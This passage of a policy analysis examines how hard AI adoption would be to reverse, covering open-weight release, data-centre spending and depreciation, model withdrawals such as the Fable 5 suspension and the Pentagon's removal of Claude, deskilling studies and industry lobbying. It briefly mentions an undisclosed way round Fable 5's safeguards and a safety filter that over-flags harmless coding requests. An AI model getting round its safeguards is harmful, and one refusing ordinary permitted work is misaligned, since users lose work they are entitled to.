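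Gomes would rather build the controls into the chips to verify what they run, under an international body with a role like that of the nuclear inspectorate. In principle this would cover published models too, but it would require replacing or adapting the chips already in use, which would take much longer than the windows above. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. A Just Security article is more sceptical about applying them to the models themselves, because developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access without stopping domestic misuse.

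If publication is the irreversible step, the best time for a government to examine a model is just before it is published. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the US government's voluntary reviews would exclude lower-cost open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the exemption reportedly covers American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Officials may therefore skip open models, which nobody can switch off after release, while reviewing closed models that their developers can.

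The exemption is easier to defend while open-weight models are clearly weaker. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and an American review wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing. But the gap is only months, and officials would need to have reviews working before it closes. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive thinks open models may carry a higher risk but wants tests for all powerful models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that open ones are riskier.

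China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft sensibly exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, since nobody can take it back. New open-source exports would still need a licence, through a simplified procedure, so they would face at least a light check before publication. The draft might encourage some developers to publish before the final rules take effect.

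## How long data centres, chips and contracts bind

Nobody can recall a published model, but training the next one takes a large data centre, and a government could refuse permission to build it. People who worry about the smaller commitments expect such refusals to become harder as companies spend more. Vanguard, the investment company, puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, and shows a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the demand of 750,000 American homes, costs $25–30 billion, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026).

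Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for most of this. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the four companies' own plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion of that between July and September. Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Amazon, for instance, spent about $28 billion of its $79 billion that quarter outside its cloud business.

It is hard to tell from the totals how long the companies are committed. Part of the money went on chips that they expect to replace by about 2032, and part on buildings that may still be standing in the 2060s. The companies have also promised to pay for a lot of equipment that their suppliers haven't made yet.

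### Four lifetimes

Chips have the shortest life. Alphabet, which owns Google, spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts because it expects them to be useful for about that long.

Many investors doubt this figure. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that they do so because more efficient hardware keeps arriving and AI chips run so hot that they may fail early. If servers last only three years, a company that spent $60 billion on them should record a cost of $20 billion a year, and recording $10 billion overstates its annual profit by $10 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues think some of these worries are exaggerated because owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Companies' own estimates also differ. For 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing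 so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a chip useless. Owners may scrap a working chip early because a newer one would make better use of the same electricity. If governments stopped the sale of new chips, owners would lose that reason and keep old chips in service for longer. A six-year life in today's accounts therefore doesn't mean that computing power would disappear within six years of such a halt.

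Buildings last much longer. Alphabet depreciates its data centres and offices over seven to 40 years. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of its buildings' useful life from 15 years to 25, which also lowered its reported capital spending. Accountants treat a 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years much like a purchase and count it as capital spending. If the building is expected to last 25 years, they treat the same lease more like ordinary rent and don't count it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reported that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, explained the change on an earnings call. The trade news site BTW Media put the reduction at about $15 billion for 2026, with no change in what Microsoft planned to build.

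Power plants and grid connections last longest. American regulators initially license nuclear reactors for 40 years and can extend the licence by 20 years at a time, and gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. Connections are also slow to obtain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how data centres in West London helped use up the local grid's capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there were told they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity. In Ireland, data centres' share of the country's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024.

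Contracts and debt vary the most in how long they bind. Alphabet (2026) disclosed in its second-quarter report that it has leases due to begin between 2026 and 2031, which it can't cancel for one to 26 years. Some of the bonds it sold this year don't mature until 2126, but they don't commit it to AI for that long, because it can repay most of its bonds early at set prices, using income from search advertising.

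| What companies have paid for or promised | How long it lasts | What people could still do with it after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Six years in Alphabet's accounts, fewer according to sceptics | Other computing, if customers want it |
| Data-centre buildings | 7–40 years (Alphabet), 25 years (Microsoft) | Ordinary cloud services |
| Power plants and grid connections | 30 years or more | Supply homes, factories and transport |
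| Leases | 1–26 years (Alphabet) | Sublet the building or negotiate a way out |
| Bonds | Up to 100 years | Repay early from other income |

The assets that last longest tend to have the most other uses, so a long life does not imply a strong commitment to AI. A new substation in West London would be at least as useful to housing developers as to data centres. Any lasting loss from a power plant is more likely to be environmental, since a gas plant that outlives the data centre it served will keep emitting carbon dioxide while it supplies other customers.

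### Promises to spend

In August 2026 Morgan Stanley searched the filings of seven large technology companies for obligations that don't yet appear as debt, Axios reported in *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had signed $1.1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Together with the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, they had also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory, networking gear and other goods. These sums are in addition to about $770 billion of debt and leases already on the balance sheets.

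Adding these commitments together probably overstates the total, because some of the same chips may be counted twice, once in Google's orders from Broadcom and again in Broadcom's orders for parts from a factory.

Commitments have grown since Morgan Stanley's count. At the end of September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to its latest filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), compared with $707 billion in Morgan Stanley's count. These include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so they aren't purely for AI. Alphabet's leases that had not begun rose from $85.2 billion to $130.5 billion in three months. In June 2026 Microsoft had $329.1 billion of such leases, according to BTW Media, up from the $92.7 billion it reported a year earlier.

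Companies can get out of some of these commitments. Axios notes that the contracts could in theory be renegotiated. Some of Microsoft's existing leases let it leave within a year. Other commitments would be harder to end because other companies already rely on them. Suppliers and developers can borrow against a signed contract with Google and start building before Google has paid anything. If Google then pulled out, a developer with one half-finished building and no other tenant would be in serious trouble long before Google was.

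Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. Some of these guarantees last up to 15 years. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet has to cover the rent, but it may use the building itself or sublet it, and after a certain period it can pay to end the guarantee.

By September, customers had also committed to buy $567.7 billion of services from Alphabet, nearly all from Google's cloud business. A government that halted AI services would therefore force both providers and customers to break commitments.

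### What a halt would destroy

Suppose a company spends $100 in the same proportions as Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with about 65% going on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate almost the same split for a typical AI data centre. If the company writes the chips down evenly over six years and the buildings over 25, its accounts would show the following amounts left when a halt came, all of which would be lost if nobody found another use for the chips and buildings.

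| Halt after | Chips left | Buildings left | Total loss | Total loss if chips last only three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $54.2 | $33.6 | $87.8 | $76.9 |
| 3 years | $32.5 | $30.8 | $63.3 | $30.8 |
| 6 years | $0 | $26.6 | $26.6 | $26.6 |

If the buildings kept half their value as ordinary data centres, the losses on the six-year assumption would fall to about $71, $48 and $13.

If companies exaggerate the life of their chips, as some critics warn investors, the spending binds everyone for less time. A halt after three years would destroy $31 instead of $63, because the chips would already be worthless.

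The table follows a single purchase, but companies buy more every year. If the table's split and lifetimes applied to Vanguard's totals, and the spending of 2026, 2025 and 2024 were one, two and three years old, about $1.15 trillion of the $1.43 trillion would not yet be depreciated. Spending has grown so fast that nearly all the assets are new, so the loss from a halt has grown too. That loss would grow much more slowly once spending levelled off.

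That $1.15 trillion is closer to an upper limit on those companies' equipment losses than a forecast of them. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many possible restrictions would still let owners use the chips. If governments stopped only the training of more capable models, owners could use the same chips to run existing ones. The equipment would also still be there when the halt ended, which is one source of the compute overhang that critics of pauses worry about.

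### Payback in about a year

Book value measures what the companies have yet to write off, which can be very different from what they have yet to earn back. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a new AI data centre pays for itself in about a year. They price a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power equipment and cooling. In October 2025 three cloud providers quoted between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent such a rack, and running it cost about $190,000.

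Those numbers imply payback in five to nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate roughly a year because they can't measure the provider's overheads, the time racks sit idle, or the discounts large customers get. The estimate assumes that the data centre is nearly always full and that prices stay close to what providers quoted in October 2025. If a provider received half the lowest quoted price and rented out the rack 70% of the time, payback would take just over two years, before overheads. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, also stress that payback depends on how long the equipment lasts, how fully customers use it and what they are willing to pay.

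A one-year payback looks optimistic for Google as a whole. Its cloud revenue rose from $13.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $24.8 billion a year later, which is about $45 billion more at an annual rate. That is about half of the $91.4 billion that Alphabet spent on property and equipment in 2025. The comparison is rough. It overstates the return by counting revenue rather than profit, but understates it by leaving out Google's own products, which use much of the equipment.

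The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September, 70% less than a year before. This fall is consistent with a fast payback, because a company that recovered every dollar within a year would still run short of cash if it nearly doubled its spending each year.

The speed of payback affects who would be hurt by a halt. If payback is quick, borrowers can repay their lenders from the first few years' rent, so a halt in year three would do little damage to the banks. But the owners would be giving up an extremely profitable business, and would presumably fight harder to keep it.

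### What money already spent can and can't justify

A *sunk cost* is money that stopping won't bring back, so it is no reason to continue. The owner of a $4.5 million rack should compare the rack's future earnings with its future costs, neither of which includes the $4.5 million. If a government concluded that running AI systems was too dangerous, the trillions already spent wouldn't make running them any safer.

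But past spending changes the costs that remain. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, running a rack costs about $190,000 a year, less than 3% of the lowest rent of $6.6 million. If the rent fell to $600,000 a year, six years of rent minus running costs would bring in about $2.5 million. The servers alone cost $3 million, so nobody would buy new ones, but anyone who already owned a rack would still make $410,000 a year by leaving it on.

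Data centres are expensive to build but cheap to run, so a fall in prices that ended nearly all new investment might shut down very little existing capacity. For the same reason, governments would find it much easier to justify a rule against new data centres than one that closes existing ones. A rule against new ones would deprive society of their benefits but save the cost of building them. Closing existing ones would give up almost all of their benefits, because it would save only the low cost of running them.

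People who stand to lose money may push for AI development to continue even when sunk costs give them no good argument for it. Lenders to half-built projects want them finished, memory makers that expanded their factories want orders to keep coming, and towns that approved a data centre for the tax income want to keep receiving it. Wang and Chen think the fragile parts of the boom are speculative data-centre projects, thinly profitable software firms and highly valued private model developers. Creditors of these projects and companies would probably be among the first to ask for help.

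Households can also come to want data centres to stay open, even if they invested nothing in them and opposed them at first. If a utility builds power lines for data centres that later close, its remaining customers might have to pay for the lines. Marciniak describes a study for Virginia's legislature, which found that data centres there were paying their full cost of service, but that the power plants and lines needed to meet future demand could add $14–37 to a typical household's monthly bill.

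The investors wouldn't all lobby in the same direction. A rule that stopped new data centres but left existing ones running would make computing power scarce and raise the rents that current owners could charge. Google and Microsoft might profit from it, while Nvidia would lose most of its business. On the second view, each new investment adds to the pressure against limits, but some of the largest investors could come to favour certain limits once they had finished building.

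### When investment has gone into reverse

The usual comparison is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when American telecommunications companies laid long-distance cables because of very optimistic forecasts of internet traffic. According to figures Marciniak takes from the economist Mark Doms, capital spending by the publicly traded companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller firms failed, but the cables stayed in the ground, and later companies used them as demand for the internet kept growing. There may also have been less waste than people thought at the time. Marciniak cites research by Christiaan Hogendorn suggesting that headline figures counted capacity that companies had only swapped or leased from one another.

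An investment boom can therefore end within two years, even when lenders, suppliers and shareholders want it to continue. That is evidence against treating spending on data centres as irreversible. But the bust did not reverse the use of the internet, and arguably helped it by leaving cheap capacity behind. If AI investment collapsed in the same way, creditors would take over the chips and rent them out at whatever price they could get. Dangerous uses of AI might then be harder to control than they are today, when a few well-known companies own most of the equipment.

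A fall as steep as the one after 2000 would cut the cloud companies' annual spending from $777 billion to about $315 billion, which is still more than they spent in 2024.

Marciniak adds that fibre is durable and useful for almost anything, whereas AI chips age quickly and may suit only certain software. Ten years after a crash, much less would remain of the chips than of the fibre, though the buildings and power lines would survive. The big AI spenders are also financially stronger than the telecommunications newcomers, because most have large profits from other businesses, while most of the newcomers were deep in debt.

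On a smaller scale, companies have cancelled data centre projects at little cost because they had not yet built anything significant. In April 2025 Microsoft halted a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and said that two of them would remain available for farming. In September Google withdrew a proposal for a campus in Indianapolis just before the city council was due to vote, and in October Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

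Local refusals also reversed very little in total. Microsoft said it would look for another site near Caledonia. After a Chilean court partly annulled the approval for a Google data centre because of its effect on Santiago's groundwater, Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling. The refusals changed where and how companies built, but total spending nearly doubled the following year. Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plans in October 2026 because outside suppliers delivered late, not because it had reconsidered.

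Stopping a data centre costs least before construction, but companies now sign for them years ahead. Some of the leases on Alphabet's books in June won't begin until 2031. If a government waits until 2030 to decide whether it wants those buildings, a developer will already have borrowed the money, a utility will have strengthened the grid and customers will have ordered the computing. The government could still say no, at roughly the prices in the table above plus legal fees.

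## Whether users can stop relying on AI

Data centres earn money only while customers keep using them, so the cost of closing them depends partly on whether those customers could manage without AI. A law firm that drafts its contracts with one company's model relies on that company. If the company disappears, the firm can move to another supplier at a *switching cost*, which is the money, time and skill it loses by changing. But if the firm no longer employs anyone who can draft a contract unaided, it relies on AI in general, and changing supplier wouldn't help if a government halted every model at once.

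Nearly all the evidence so far is about losing one supplier or one model. Three withdrawals show how users cope with that.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

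Programs that called Fable 5 began to get errors. Vercel, whose gateway passes companies' requests to many AI models, told customers it didn't know if or when access would return, as devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported. Users had adopted the model quickly. In Fable 5's first four days, the gateway received 22 requests for it for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

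The suspension of Fable 5 did little damage, mainly because the model had been out for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most large companies hadn't yet built it into their products. Customers could also send the same requests to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) warns that switching models works less well for tasks that only the best models can do, which people may have to take over again. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, saying it disarmed defenders.

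On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safety filter the company added to satisfy the government also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The order alarmed European companies more than the outage hurt them. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*). Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French company ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies already used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon wrote in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*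 that the restrictions were pushing large companies to spread their work across suppliers faster.

Evidence that anyone changed much because of the order is harder to find. According to Grosswald (2026), France's prime minister announced on 16 June that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American firm Palantir with ChapsVision, citing the order as the reason. The announcement came only four days after the order, so the agency had probably been considering the move already. ChapsVision also told Reuters that it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

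Open-weight models' share of the text passing through Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Their low price, about a tenth of the average, may explain more of the rise than the order does. Anthropic still received 61% of all spending on the gateway in June, about the same share as in April, even though its best public model was unavailable for most of the month.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

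The US Department of Defense chose to stop using Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to remove its products. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then widely embedded in military and national security systems.

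Hegseth's six-month deadline, originally 27 August, slipped twice. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own version of the April order, which was less than a page long.

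Claude was hard to find because software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Anthropic. The March memo allowed exemptions for critical activities with "no viable alternative", and an expert quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) took this as a sign of how hard the ban would be to carry out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on the old one takes much longer.

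As of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Two weeks later a federal appeals court upheld the designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutional. If Anthropic wins, contractors may have to undo some of the removal.

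The Pentagon, which can give orders to its own staff and put requirements on its contractors, planned to replace Claude in about seven months. The replacements were other companies' models, including some tuned for military use, so it never had to work without AI.

In a survey for the software company Zapier, 89% of business leaders believed they could change AI supplier within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to switch, and 58% of those said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Only 6% could stop using their main supplier without any disruption, according to Business Wire. Zapier sells tools for connecting different companies' software, so it benefits when customers worry about being tied to one supplier. Many companies do manage to change at least the model itself. In a survey published by Dataiku, another vendor, 55% of chief information officers had changed language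 models at least once, mostly to save money.

### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested. Many missed GPT-4o's warmth more than any particular ability, and some described it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People objected again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users couldn't select it and subscribers had to pick it from a menu. Even so, OpenAI removed it far more easily after most people had had six months to get used to its replacement.

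| Withdrawal | Notice | What happened next | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Back within days for subscribers | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Permanent in ChatGPT | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months, later seven | Ban still in force in mid-November | Other companies' models |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Back after 19 days | Opus 4.8 and competitors' models |

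These cases are good evidence that people can give up a particular model, and that the change goes more smoothly when they have time and something similar to move to. They are weak evidence about a general halt in AI use, because every group of users still had AI.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is a slightly closer test of whether users can stop, since few comparable chatbots existed then. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some people kept using ChatGPT through tools that bypass internet blocks. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so hardly anyone had forgotten how to work without it.

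### How widely firms use AI

Many firms don't yet use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the figure was 55%. In the United States, a Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and those firms employed about a third of the workforce.

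Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70% said their firms used AI. The results presumably differ because the surveys reached different firms and counted different things as use. More than 80% of the executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, which bears more directly on dependence. Such firms could probably stop using AI next month with little disruption.

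In Zapier's survey, 27% of leaders said they already relied on AI for most or all of their operations. The survey covers large companies, so its results aren't comparable with the official figures. But those figures are about a year old, and AI agents have since become able to do much longer tasks, so reliance has probably deepened.

### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics adopted it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one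 adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before adoption and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the doctors lost skill, they lost it within three months while still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. That seems very fast, and there are other possible explanations. The clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced, so something besides skill had probably changed, perhaps the mix of patients. The result is worrying enough to justify a larger study, but it doesn't establish how much skill doctors lose.

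Randomised experiments have tested a slightly different question, whether people who use AI learn less to begin with. Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, and the AI group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

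*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with almost 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students with only their books. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students scored 17% worse than those who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

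None of these studies retested people after a few months of unaided practice, so they can't show whether the skill comes back. The nearest comparison is from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation they normally used. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. People also generally relearn things faster than they first learned them. An experienced doctor who had lost some skill to AI would therefore probably recover much of it with practice, though she might miss growths in some patients in the meantime.

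A student or junior programmer who never learned a skill would have to learn it from scratch. Reversing their reliance on AI would then take as long as the training does, provided that someone can still teach the skill.

### What turns use into dependence

Employers can lose a skill without any individual losing it, if they stop hiring the people who would have learned it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's pandemic hiring may explain part of this, but we would expect the same pattern if firms used AI for the simple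 work on which beginners learn.

A hypothetical example shows how slowly a gap in a profession's workforce closes. Suppose careers last 40 years, so that 2.5% of the original workforce retires each year, and training takes five years. If nobody joins for ten years, the workforce shrinks by a quarter. Employers then start training people again, but another eighth of the original workforce retires before the first trainees finish, leaving 62.5%. If employers take on twice the usual number each year, they need another 15 years to fill the gap, so undoing the ten-year pause in hiring takes 20 years.

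Organisations also rebuild their work around AI. The Pentagon's contractors had trouble even listing where they used Claude, after using it for only a fairly short time. A company that redesigns its claims department around AI will also have dropped the forms, handbooks and supervisors that the old method needed. METR found a milder dependence among programmers when it tried to repeat an experiment in which developers do some of their tasks without AI. In February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

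Dependence on AI may be hardest to undo when an organization relies on its speed. Suppose an insurer's 20 staff can handle 1,000 claims a day with AI but only 200 without it. An outage of 13 working days, roughly as long as the June suspension, would leave a backlog of 10,400 claims. If the staff could handle 1,200 a day once the AI came back, they would need 52 working days to clear it. To give up AI for good, the insurer would have to hire 80 more people or serve far fewer customers.

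An insurer that gave up AI alone would be at a disadvantage. If a government required every insurer to stop, none would fall behind the others, although customers would pay more. Firms might therefore accept a general halt more easily than a voluntary one. A general halt wouldn't help security teams, because hackers wouldn't obey it and could still use GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models, which will remain available whatever governments decide. Security teams may be among the first users who cannot safely stop relying on AI.

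### Pilot early, commit late

Firms can slow this process by trying AI before they reorganise around it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, works out when that pays. In his model a firm can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A year later, everyone sees how good AI has become, and a firm that piloted or waited can then decide whether to deploy. Full deployment has a cost $I$ that the firm can't recover. The yearly benefit is $Akm$, where $A$ is how much the task matters to the firm, $k$ is the firm's own skill at using AI, and $m$ is how good AI is. The values of the three choices are:

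$$\text{deploy} = Ak_0m_0 - I + \delta A(k_0 + d)\,[m_0 + \rho(\mu_M - m_0)]$$

$$\text{pilot} = -p + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(A(k_0+\ell)M - I,\ 0)]$$

$$\text{wait} = \delta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Ak_0M - I,\ 0)]$$

Here $k_0$ and $m_0$ are today's values, $M$ is the uncertain quality of next year's AI, $\mu_M$ is its average, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The firm learns $d$ from deploying and $\ell$ from piloting, which costs $p$. The most important term is $\rho$, the share of AI's improvement that a firm can use without paying for a new installation. It is low for a firm that has written its procedures around one model's quirks and high for one that can easily swap models.

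Take some made-up numbers, with no discounting. Let $A$ and $k_0$ be 1, today's AI be worth 10, and next year's be worth 16 or 32 with equal probability. Deploying costs 20, a pilot costs 2, and either one raises the firm's skill by a quarter. If the firm can capture only 10% of the improvement, the choices come out as follows:

- Deploy now: 10 − 20 + 1.25 × (10 + 0.1 × 14) = 4.25.
- Pilot, then decide: −2 + 0.5 × (1.25 × 32 − 20) = 8. In the bad case the firm only breaks even by deploying.
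- Wait, then decide: 0.5 × (32 − 20) = 6.

Faster progress can strengthen the case for holding back. If next year's AI were better by 2 in both cases, the pilot would be worth 10.5 and waiting 7, but deploying now would rise only to 4.5, because the firm could use little of the improvement. Greater uncertainty also favours piloting and waiting. But a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

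Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the model is theoretical, with no data on what firms do. It also leaves out competition, which is probably the main reason firms deploy early. A firm that expects rivals to take its customers in the coming year would count that loss against both piloting and waiting.

In the example, a firm does best to deploy at once if $\rho$, the share of the improvement it can capture, is above about 31%. Forrester and Gartner both advise companies to make it easy to swap models, which is sensible protection against another suspension like June's. But in Tewari's model, being able to swap models also gives firms a reason to deploy fully and sooner. Following the advice would therefore make them less dependent on any one supplier, but dependent on AI sooner.

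In the model, a firm cannot stop using AI after deploying it, and its skill can only grow. Neither is a problem for a paper about profits, but a firm that wanted to be able to stop would have to pay separately to keep training people for work the software can already do.

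## Whether the AI industry's political power closes the time for regulation

If enough of the people who depend on AI oppose limits on it, a government could work out which rules it needs but be unable to pass them. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers and a rising interest group, and worries that policymakers will lose. American politics since 2025 has been a first test of that worry, and the industry has done worse than would be expected from its spending.

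### How growth becomes political power

Growing companies can afford more lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 1,552 lobbyists hired to work on AI issues in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. It counted lobbyists once for each client, so the 2023 figure represents 2,136 different people. The count ends before most of the current investment boom. Companies and rich investors can also fund *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

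Investment creates allies outside the industry. A member of Congress who might ignore a software company in another state will probably listen to the firm building a data centre in her district. Some of this support is temporary, because a data centre needs many builders for a year or two and few staff afterwards. Construction workers therefore have the most to lose from a halt while companies are still building.

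Governments also become customers of AI companies, and officials who rely on a supplier may hesitate to punish it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is evidence against this, but the Pentagon could switch to Anthropic's competitors. It would not have that alternative if all of them opposed the same rule. Officials may also come to see the industry's interests as the country's. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

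Expertise is moving to the companies too. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), about 20% of new AI PhDs went to industry two decades ago, compared with around 70% today. The number of AI research posts at universities has barely changed since 2006, while industry positions have grown eightfold. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous may therefore have to ask the company that sells it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that regulators find it hard not to defer to such companies.

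Companies can also influence the published evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains from casting doubt on risks and calling for more research before anyone acts, much as the makers of leaded petrol did. It objects that five of the 17 authors of a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the article was right. Some people with no financial interest in AI also think governments should learn more before they legislate.

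### Callander's race

Steven Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, sets out his model in words, without equations. It has four main assumptions:

- People learn about AI's harms mostly by using it, so knowledge grows as the industry grows. Callander takes this from the economist Joshua Gans.
- The industry's political power grows with its size too.
- Politicians respond to whoever can deliver votes. They can safely ignore voters who are unaware of an issue or wouldn't change their vote over it.
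- An industry with enough power can stop policymakers from intervening.

This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma in which the industry's political power makes control difficult. How difficult it is to reverse AI adoption therefore depends partly on how widely AI has been adopted.

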